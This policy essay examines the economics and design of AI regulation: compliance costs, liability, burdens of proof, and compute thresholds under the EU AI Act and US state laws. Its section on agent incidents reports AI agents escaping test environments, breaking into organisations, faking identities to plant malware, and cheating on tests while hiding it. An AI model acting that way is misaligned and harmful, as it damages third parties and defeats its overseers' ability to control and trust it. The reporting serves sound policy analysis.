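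*Making digital regulation work*, a short account of the same research, gives 6–12 months per standard and annual costs starting at about €200,000 for small and medium-sized companies. The differences suggest that all these figures are rough. The companies were also forecasting costs they had not yet paid, and they had a reason to emphasise them while deadlines could still change. Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI Association, and Jäck works for an institute linked to the investment firm General Catalyst. They recommended postponing the duties, and the EU did so the following year.

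Direct compliance costs look small for developers of frontier models. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) put them at 0.07–1.34% of the total investment in a large model under the strictest rules then under negotiation. The highest figure would add $1.34 million to a $100 million model, which a developer with yearly revenue of $10 billion earns in little more than an hour. The Future Society made the estimate before the law was final and used it to argue for stricter rules, but even if the true cost were several times higher, it would be modest for such a company and far less than the loss of a month's sales.

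Small developers may have left the market in large numbers after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. The law gave people more control over their personal data and required app developers to ask permission for uses such as targeted advertising. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that the law drove out about a third of available apps and that the number of new ones fell by half. Using an economic model, they estimated that the law also reduced the total benefit to consumers by about a third. NBER's summary of the study, *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, adds that apps became less intrusive.

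Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study had no control group and probably overestimated how many apps the law had removed. If Google had deleted old or low-quality apps at about the same time, for example, the result would have looked similar. A good control group is hard to find because so many apps are available both in Europe and elsewhere.

Other research also points to costs, but measures different things. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that European technology start-ups raised less money than American ones after the GDPR took effect. Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* cites a study of 61 countries in which companies heavily exposed to European markets lost an average of 8% of their profits and 2% of their sales. Small technology companies lost more, while large IT service providers showed no significant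 decline. The GDPR applied to millions of businesses that handle personal data, so this evidence is more relevant to AI rules for ordinary companies than to rules for a few frontier developers.

Some governments exempt small companies from regulations, but an exemption can discourage them from growing. In France, a company with 50 employees has to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen found that the share of companies that innovate drops sharply just below that size. When demand grew in their export markets, companies just under the threshold also responded with fewer inventions than other companies did.

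Aghion and colleagues estimate that the French rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The loss is confined to minor improvements, because a company that is going to cross the threshold anyway has reason to try for an invention large enough to justify the extra cost. They note that they counted only the costs of the rules, which could still be worthwhile if people value job security highly.

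The French estimate cannot predict the effect of the revenue threshold in California's SB 53, because it concerns labour law with thousands of companies close to the size limit. SB 53 took effect in 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how it affects long-term research or investment.

### Uncertainty and liability

In the 1980s, DuPont and other large chemical companies sold materials to makers of medical implants, but these sales were a small part of the chemical companies' business. Then jaw implants made by Vitek began to fail. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and many patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material for the implants and could afford to pay damages. Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. Suppliers began to withdraw from the whole implant market, including products unrelated to the failures, such as heart valves.

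Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared US patents for implants with those for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, excluding jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. Patenting fell more among American companies than foreign ones, which had better access to other suppliers, so a general fall in demand for implants is unlikely to explain the result.

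In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices were worth at least $4.1 billion a year. They did not estimate how many injuries the fall in new devices might have prevented.

Some AI companies are in a similar position to DuPont. A few developers supply general-purpose models to many smaller businesses, and a developer that earned little from medical start-ups might stop serving them if it had to pay for their mistakes. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where this could happen, especially if harm is hard to predict and the smaller companies would go bankrupt before paying damages. Legislators considering the liability rules in the SAFE AI Act would need to decide how far those rules extend. The comparison is weaker for a developer's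 own chatbot, because a company cannot leave its main market as easily as DuPont could stop supplying implant makers.

Liability does not always reduce innovation. Galasso and Luo describe an earlier study in which American manufacturers with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research. In their own earlier work, they found that medical device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice claims, perhaps because doctors then had less reason to demand safer equipment. Suppliers in the implant case faced a risk that was large, hard to predict and out of proportion to what they earned from the market.

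Vague duties have added to costs under the AI Act too. The Commission surveyed companies that had pledged to prepare early for the law. Of those that answered, 54% said they already trained staff in AI but had paid extra to comply with the Act's training duty because they did not know exactly what it required. One in five expected the cost of the duties for high-risk AI systems to rise by at least 80% without harmonised standards or similar tools, and another 27% expected an increase of 20–50%.

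Those companies might prefer a demanding standard they can read now to a lighter one that arrives years later. Postponing a duty gives them time to prepare, but it can prolong uncertainty if they expect legislators to change the rules again. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), which draws on 15 interviews and a focus group, found broad support for the Act's objectives but concerns about how it would work in practice.

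### When rules lead to safer products

Counting new products or patents can miss a change in what companies invent. Galasso and Luo found in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* that lawsuits over medical devices reduced the number of new products in the affected categories. But companies did not patent less, and the lawsuits seem to have led them to develop safer devices.

The business scholar Michael Porter argued in the 1990s that well-designed environmental rules could lead companies to find improvements they had overlooked. In the weak version of this "Porter hypothesis", rules increase innovation of the kind they call for. In the strong version, that innovation earns or saves a company more than it spends on compliance. Research has supported the weak version more often than the strong one. A 1997 study that Galasso and Luo cite found that companies facing stricter environmental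 standards spent more on research but did not necessarily obtain more patents.

A rule requiring better safeguards on AI models would therefore probably increase research on safeguards, but legislators should not assume that it would pay for itself. Porter himself thought some legal pressure did harm, and in 1990 he called American product liability "so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation".

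Governments can also encourage safer products by increasing demand for them. Galasso and Luo cite research on three policies intended to increase the use of existing vaccines. After these policies, the number of clinical trials for new vaccines rose 2.5-fold. Companies had a larger market for new vaccines, which a testing requirement alone does not provide.

Safety rules might increase demand for AI by making customers trust it more. In interviews with Kilian and colleagues, some established healthcare and legal technology companies said they expected the AI Act to have this effect, and legal technology companies saw a chance to stand out by complying. The companies were describing their hopes rather than measured sales. Newer companies were more worried that the standards would keep them out of the market.

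The implant case also shows that an accident can slow innovation across an industry. Vitek's failed products led to lawsuits that set back inventors working on unrelated implants, so better testing before they went on sale might have prevented much of the 36% fall in patenting. An AI accident could likewise set back developers who had no part in it if it led suppliers, insurers or governments to treat every developer as equally dangerous.

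### Which costs weigh most on small firms

Fixed costs and uncertainty are usually the hardest for small firms to bear. The table uses a cost of €200,000 a year, which is within the range from the European interviews. Its other entries are likely effects, not measurements.

| Effect | Company with 20 employees | Company with 4,000 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed compliance cost | €10,000 per employee | €50 per employee |
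| Delay | Six months uses up half of a year's cash | Older products still bring in revenue, but rivals may win customers |
| Uncertainty | Managers must interpret the law themselves or pay for advice | In-house lawyers can follow the drafts and often comment on them |
| Change in research | May have to redesign its only product, or may find a market for safety tools | Can move staff between projects |

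A company's experience of regulation matters as well as its size. Healthcare companies that already followed medical device rules told Kilian and colleagues they felt better prepared for the AI Act than companies in education, which had less experience of regulation. Exempting small firms does not always protect them from the costs. Kilian and colleagues expect many companies outside the high-risk category to follow the standards anyway, to reassure customers and reduce their legal risk.

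For frontier developers competing to release new models, delay and uncertainty probably matter much more than the cost of paperwork. Economists could measure part of the cost of delay and uncertainty by studying the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026. They could compare the output of companies that relied on the model with that of similar companies that used a competitor's, before, during and after the 19 days it was unavailable.

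## How much evidence should be needed before regulating

Economists can roughly estimate what a safety rule costs, but nobody can count the disasters it prevents, and the worst accidents people fear from AI have never happened. A government that regulates before the evidence is clear may impose a useless or even harmful rule, but if it waits, people may suffer the harm before any rule exists. Bengio and colleagues call this choice the "evidence dilemma".

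Approving drugs too quickly or too slowly can harm patients. American regulators avoided most of the thalidomide disaster by asking for more evidence, but slow approvals later shortened other patients' lives.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a law lets an AI agent cause serious damage in at most 1 in 1,000 tasks, and an agent has completed 1,000 test tasks without a failure. By the rule of three, its true failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about 3 in 1,000, so the test doesn't settle whether it meets the limit. The agent stays off the market if the developer has to prove that it meets the limit, but goes on sale if the regulator has to prove that it exceeds the limit.

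The precautionary principle puts more of the burden of proof on whoever wants to take the risk. In a mild version, which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A stricter version requires the developer to show that a product is safe before selling it.

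Precaution makes most sense for harms from which society could not recover. Even small risks of such harm add up when taken repeatedly. If, for illustration, each new generation of models carried a 1% chance of irreversible disaster, the chance of a disaster over 50 generations would be about 40%, and the benefits of earlier models could not make up for it. Developers also know their models best and earn the profit, so it is reasonable to ask them to pay for proof that the models are safe.

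Under "permissionless innovation", a phrase popularised by the American policy analyst Adam Thierer, people may try new technologies by default. Critics have to show serious harm before the government steps in, and courts deal with most damage afterwards. Supporters can point out that nobody can prove a general-purpose model safe in every use, so a strict burden of proof on developers would forbid almost everything. Officials also have a reason to be too cautious, because patients harmed by an AI diagnosis can complain, while those who would have been saved by an unreleased tool don't know it.

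Precaution gives little guidance on how plausible a danger has to be to justify regulation. Delay can also be dangerous if a model would have helped defenders find a software flaw before attackers did. Permissionless innovation works only if someone can trace the harm to a company that can pay for it.

The MONITOR Act, a bill before Congress, would require approval before release, which puts more of the burden on developers and less on officials than a law that only lets the government block dangerous models. Anthropic has circulated a draft of the latter kind of law. According to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026), it would let the government block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control.

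The journalist Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that the draft bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Even an exact figure for the harm does not settle how probable the harm must be before the government can act, and the probability of harm is usually the hardest part to estimate.

### Rules that produce evidence

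In a July 2025 article in *Science*, Rishi Bommasani and 19 other researchers proposed a way to ease the dilemma. They argue that evidence should guide AI policy, and that policy should also speed up the collection of evidence. The 20 researchers included all three leaders of California's expert group, whose report had come out six weeks earlier.

Fields differ on what counts as credible evidence. Health officials generally look for randomised trials or observational data, while economic policymakers also accept theoretical work such as forecasts. Medicine has formal systems for grading the strength of evidence, but AI policy is only starting to develop them.

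Bommasani and colleagues follow the first *International AI Safety Report* in listing scams, sexual images made without consent, bias and privacy violations among the harms that AI already causes. They found only partial evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks, large effects on jobs and loss of control. The evidence on hacking and loss of control has grown considerably since then.

One proposal is for policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the risk an AI system adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. Suppose that 5% of amateurs can complete a certain attack with an internet search engine and 7% can do it with a new model. The model's marginal risk is 2 percentage points, and a rule for that model could remove at most those 2 points. Better security might also stop some of the 5% who don't need the model. Measuring marginal risk therefore helps a government decide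 where to intervene.

But the result depends heavily on the baseline. If nine later models each add another 2 points, the success rate reaches 25%, even though each model adds little to the one before. Bommasani and colleagues use search engines as their example of an existing technology, but when Anthropic defended Fable 5 in June 2026, it compared the model with other AI models, which is a much easier test to pass. Marginal risk can also be used to argue for waiting, as when Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should keep to existing regulation until they understand the marginal risks of AI.

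Most of the proposals from Bommasani and colleagues would tell officials and the public more:

- Governments should encourage developers to test models before release, with help from trusted outsiders who disclose how much time and access they had.
- Large companies should have to disclose more about their safety practices, to the public as well as to governments.
- Officials should monitor harm after release, for example through a database of incidents.
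- The law should protect researchers who test models in good faith. Many companies' terms of service forbid the jailbreaks that such tests require, so a researcher risks losing access or facing legal action.

They would also strengthen defences that are useful with or without AI, such as software security and checks on people who order materials for making biological weapons. They suggest agreeing in advance which evidence would trigger which response for dangers that experts still dispute.

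### The danger of a high bar

In an earlier version of the argument, published in 2024, some of these researchers wrote that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard can prevent governments from ever getting the evidence.

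Their main reason is that existing evidence is a biased sample of the risks. Companies choose what to reveal. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and the company never published a report on what went wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily check whether a model insults a group of people, but subtle prejudice in how it describes them is harder to detect.

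A harm that has never happened leaves no record. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine missions safely before it broke apart on the tenth. Nine safe flights are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 28% with 95% confidence.

Casper and colleagues also compare AI with tobacco and fossil fuels, whose industries called for more research to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic measures. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

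The comparison with tobacco shows how companies can misuse uncertainty, but it does not show that AI's critics are right. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer. Nobody had comparable evidence in 2024 that AI would cause mass casualties. The tobacco precedent is most relevant when a developer keeps evidence of harm private.

To decide which rules can come first, Casper and colleagues separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They think weak evidence is a legitimate but not decisive reason to postpone substantive rules, but a reason to adopt process rules. They propose 15 goals, grouped here by what each would reveal.

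| What people would learn | Goals |
|---|---|
| Which models exist and how developers made them | Registration of models; basic information and intended behaviour; records of computing resources |
| What could go wrong | Risk assessments by the developer; independent risk assessments |
| What the developer is doing about it | Plans to reduce risks; descriptions of security measures; shutdown procedures |
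| What happens in use | Monitoring reports; incident reports; labels on AI-generated content |
| Whether the records are honest and adequate | A government AI institute; access to documents; comparison of developers' records in court; protection for whistleblowers |

Casper and colleagues say lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, because opponents could use the documents in court. If records were compulsory, companies could not follow that advice, and a court could compare a careless developer with a careful one. Requiring records would also partly address Figueroa and colleagues' concern that the threat of a fine discourages companies from looking for harm.

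They probably underestimate the costs. They call the burden of registering a model practically negligible, which is plausible for a frontier developer but less so for a small company. A process rule can also delay a product as effectively as a ban. If a developer must obtain an independent assessment before release, and qualified assessors are booked for the next three months, the release is delayed by at least that long.

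### What still divides the two sides

The *Science* paper, published five months after the critique, no longer states the high bar for committal policies. It also discloses industry ties that Casper and colleagues had criticised the earlier version for omitting. Both groups now cite tobacco and fossil fuels as warnings and want more disclosure, independent testing and incident reporting, though they still differ on how to achieve these.

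| Question | Bommasani and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Should developers have to assess models before release? | Governments should encourage it | Governments can require it, including an independent assessment |
| Should duties depend on training computation? | Only with other criteria and a process for updating them | Yes for process rules, where mistakes cost little |
| How important is scientific consensus? | Governments should help researchers reach it | Industries have used calls for consensus to delay action |

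Neither group says what a government should do when a danger is plausible, the evidence is weak and the only effective response is to stop a release. The US Commerce Department faced roughly this decision over Fable 5. More disclosure beforehand would have given officials better information, but they would still have needed a rule for acting on it.

### How the agent incidents changed the argument

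In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had left a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified in the Senate that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents for a cybersecurity evaluation and that roughly 700 took part in the break-in (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

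Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations, none of which had noticed (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026). On 5 August, OpenAI and Britain's AISI revealed further escapes, including one in which an agent faked identities to plant malware (Constantin, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, 2026).

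Human mistakes contributed to the incidents. Anthropic had relaxed its usual safeguards for the tests, and it found no sign that Claude was pursuing a goal of its own. OpenAI's case is more worrying because, according to Painter, its agents cheated on their tests and spent days trying to hide it. The incidents don't show how likely a catastrophe is, but they make it much harder to dismiss loss of control as hypothetical.

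The break-ins also support the case for compulsory reporting. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's announcement, although they already contained evidence of the break-ins. At the Senate hearing on 30 September, Senator Andy Kim worried that companies might never disclose many other incidents. Earlier that month, senators from both parties had demanded information from OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

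A law that applies only from release might not cover the agents, because they caused harm during testing. The EU legislated early, but its AI Act may not cover this case, which is one of the first to test the law seriously. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers these tests. In October, the EU's AI Office asked developers about security, outside evaluation and monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies in early December (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

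The incidents also exposed a weakness in permissionless innovation, which relies on courts to deal with harm afterwards. The White House wants lawsuits to keep AI safe without new rules, but experts cited in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) say American law may not cover such agents. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that criminal laws often require proof of human intent, which is hard to apply to an autonomous system. He urged them to consider strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was not careless, when agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure.

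Senator Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the hearing, also wants developers to pay for the damage. The White House and much of his party disagree with him, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). A week later, the Democratic representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act to make it easier for outsiders to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) describes renewed calls for liability rules in Europe after the EU withdrew an earlier proposal.

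Other campaigners want preventive rules. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups in asking the Senate for binding safety standards and compulsory independent audits. They cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts.

The FRONTIER Act shows how far the debate in Congress moved. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, within days of OpenAI's disclosure, so they had probably written most of it before then. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes a bill that would require transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws. By December, the revised bill would let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place. The incidents probably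 contributed to that change, as did the whistleblowers and the dispute over Fable 5.

### Would stricter rules help China?

American opponents of stricter rules often argue that the rules would let China catch up. At the September hearing, Senator Gary Peters said that slowing development could put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not impose similar limits. Senator Joni Ernst supported stronger safeguards but said that China would not pause if America did.

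The strength of this argument depends on how long the delay is and how large the lead is. AISI found a gap of four to seven months between downloadable and closed models. Several leading Chinese companies publish their models for download, so this gap is a rough indication of the lead.

| Delay | Share of a four-month lead | Share of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 19 days (withdrawal of Fable 5) | 16% | 9% |
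| 30 days (maximum access under the June order) | 25% | 14% |
| 90 days (an earlier White House plan) | 74% | 42% |

These shares are based on the assumption that a delay in release sets back the developer's progress by the same amount, which is usually too pessimistic. A developer can train its next model while officials test the current one, so every model might reach the public 30 days late, but the delays would not add up. If each review instead stopped all work for 30 days, a five-month development cycle would become a six-month one. After two years the developer would be about four months behind, enough to lose a four-month lead. A government that worries about China therefore has good reason to avoid halting research, but much less reason to reject a short review.

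China also regulates AI. Casper and colleagues found that by February 2025 China had fully adopted three of their 15 goals and partly adopted six. The EU had fully adopted nine, and the US federal government only one, setting up a government institute. At the hearing, Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that a country that restricts the internet and social media so heavily would let AI agents operate freely. But China's rules at the time mostly covered recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI services, and controlling what a chatbot says need not slow the development of more capable models.

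Theft could shrink a leading developer's lead more than a short review would. A rival that stole a model would gain months of progress at once, although it would still need enough chips to run it. For security alone to justify a 30-day delay, a developer with a four-month lead would need the delay to lower the chance of theft by about 25 percentage points. A three-day security check would need to lower it by only 2.5 points. The risk of theft is therefore a good argument for strict security rules, which a company can often follow without delaying a release, but a weaker one for long reviews.

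Accidents can slow a leader as well. After the Hugging Face break-in, an advocacy group sued OpenAI for an injunction against unauthorised access to other people's computers, and the company could also face an EU fine. But OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 models, so the incident did not stop its progress. A much worse accident might lead a government to halt development, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely that is.

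### Preparing society

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) shift attention from the release of models to what happens afterwards. They expect AI to improve quickly and transform society, but they think the pace of change will depend more on people and organisations than on the models' abilities. They disagree both with people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and with those who want to protect existing institutions from change. Narayanan and Kapoor set out part of this view in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI with electricity and the internet.

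They call resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that governments can rely on making models safe or keeping them out of the wrong hands. An attack in Mexico supports their point. Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos told senators that an AI system had guided an attacker towards the control network of a water utility in Monterrey and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

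Kapoor and colleagues also want to reform institutions. If AI speeds up the discovery of promising drugs, for example, clinical trials may become the main cause of delay. They would then ask how to make drug testing quicker and more efficient. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but oppose preserving the status quo for its own sake.

People who expect fast and severe risks doubt that society will have time to adapt. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told senators that leading developers could have fully automated AI researchers within two years. He called the recent incidents "our warning shots" and wanted independent evaluation throughout a model's development. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described companies putting AI in charge of building its own successors. Gaudette said many small American utilities still lack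 the staff and money to monitor their networks properly, so even simple defences may take years to spread.

Each side would have reason to reconsider if it became clear how soon AI could do research by itself. In tests that Kapoor and colleagues describe, expert reviewers firmly rejected papers written by frontier agents. Those results date from July 2026 or earlier, and stronger models have come out since. The group plans to repeat the tests regularly. If agents begin to pass them, resilience will still be useful, but governments will have less time to build it and a stronger reason to slow the most capable models in the meantime.

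## Deciding which systems get the most scrutiny

A government that wants to check or slow the most dangerous models must first identify them. Hugging Face alone hosts more than two million models, most of which could do little harm, and thoroughly testing just one can take several weeks.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 new systems appear in a year, ten of them dangerous, and that a testing institute has 2,000 working days. If it tests every system for two days, and a two-day test exposes a dangerous system 30% of the time, it finds three of the ten. It could instead spend one day on each system to identify the 50 most worrying, then test those for 20 days each. If the 50 include nine of the dangerous systems and the longer test exposes 80% of them, it finds about seven. Most developers also get their answer sooner. However, one dangerous system gets through after only a one-day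 check.

### What the current laws cover

The EU's AI Act sorts most systems by use, regardless of size. Its high-risk list covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, policing, migration, and the courts and elections. AI safety components in products such as medical devices also count as high-risk if the product already needs an outside check. Software in a listed area is exempt from the high-risk rules if it does only a minor task, such as sorting incoming documents, unless it profiles people.

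Companies may struggle to tell whether their systems count as high-risk. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute, a German organisation, tried to classify 106 business AI systems under the draft law. It judged 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not classify the other 40%.

A general-purpose model has no single use, so legislators classified these models by the amount of computation used to train them, counted in operations (single additions or multiplications). American states also consider the developer's revenue, which exempts small companies from the heaviest duties.

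| Law | Who or what it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Models above 10²⁵ operations, or others that the Commission designates | Notify the Commission within two weeks; evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents |
| SB 53 (California), all frontier developers | Developers of a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
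| SB 53, large frontier developers | The same, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Also publish and follow a safety framework |
| RAISE Act (New York), from 1 January 2027 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours |

A model above the EU threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer can argue that it doesn't, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or its number of users. California's definition is more rigid. It counts the computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for good answers) as well as for the first training run, according to Davis Polk's *California governor signs Transparency Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*.

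New York's legislature originally aimed the RAISE Act at developers that spent more than $100 million on computation, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and amendments then aligned its scope with California's. Illinois has since passed a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

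A revenue test can miss a start-up that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing yet. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a federal law that would close this gap by also counting research spending. The law would cover developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and have either more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending. These developers would have to hire independent evaluators.

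Even when a law covers a developer, it may not cover a particular incident. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage (Inside Global Tech, *California governor signs landmark AI safety legislation*, 2025). When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). In November 2026, the Governor of California announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

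### Estimating training computation

For a standard language model, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the model performs two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

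Meta's Llama 3.1 models fall on either side of the EU threshold. The version with 70 billion parameters learned from about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

This is below 10²⁵. The largest version has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

The larger model's training compute is therefore almost four times the EU threshold but well under California's. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, would use 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations and exceed both thresholds.

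Hardware records provide a way to check the formula's answer. Meta reported using 30.84 million chip-hours to train the largest Llama model, and each chip can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second. If the chips averaged 40% of that speed, they performed about 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations, some 16% more than the formula's answer. A gap of that size matters only for a model close to a threshold.

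Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Counting all the parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly place the model above the EU threshold. The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, where a model generates many trial answers, so a developer has to add that computation separately.

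### Why regulators chose computation

The idea of using training computation to decide which systems get the most scrutiny is based on research into scaling laws. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss, its error in predicting text, falls smoothly as training computation grows. Each tenfold increase cut the loss by about 11%. Developers can estimate computation before training starts, so a regulator could use it as a sign of a model's ability before there is a model to test.

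In 2023 Markus Anderljung and colleagues discussed 10²⁶ training operations as a possible threshold for defining frontier models in regulation. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the same figure to decide which developers had to report to the government. EU negotiators settled on 10²⁵ a few weeks later.

Researchers soon warned against relying too heavily on these numbers. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use computation as a first filter to pick out models for a closer look, but not as the only basis for deciding which safeguards a model needs. Sara Hooker was more sceptical, pointing out that smaller models often outperform larger ones and that developers can improve a model without more training, for example by letting it work longer on each answer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* took a position closer to Heim and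 Koessler's. It preferred computation to other measures of cost but advised governments to combine it with other evidence.

### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

Kaplan, now at Anthropic, supplied strong evidence for the sceptics on 4 December 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders' estimates had usually been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes Anthropic's later clarification that the figure included reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage.

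Most of those models therefore probably fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic is still covered if it has trained even one model above the compute threshold, and a reply to the forum post notes that Fable and Mythos may well have exceeded it. But SB 53 would not require Anthropic to publish a report with each new model below the threshold. Anthropic does so anyway, though a less careful developer with equally efficient methods might not.

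Estimates of efficiency gains suggest how fast the problem grows. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, a gain of nearly threefold a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues put the gain at about sixfold a year. The table shows how many operations a developer would need to match a model that took 10²⁶ when the threshold was set.

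| Years later | Threefold gain a year | Sixfold gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

The computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls tenfold in about two years at the slower rate, and in about 15 months at the faster rate. California's threshold was 10²⁶ operations when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. At the faster rate, a model as capable as one trained at that threshold then will need only 10²⁵ operations by January 2027.

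These figures may overstate what a small developer can do, because some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones (Davidson, 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). A company with a tenth of the computing power might therefore get less than the full gain.

The largest training runs keep growing. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that the computation used to train notable models had grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had used the most, an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. About half of the notable models have no figure, including many of the newest, so a regulator would have to get the numbers from the developers.

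A fixed threshold thus covers more models each year while missing others that are just as capable. The threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient if a law is meant to catch any model above a certain level of danger, but it may have to rise if the law is meant to catch only the few most advanced models. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year, partly because the law could otherwise cover many more developers, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass.

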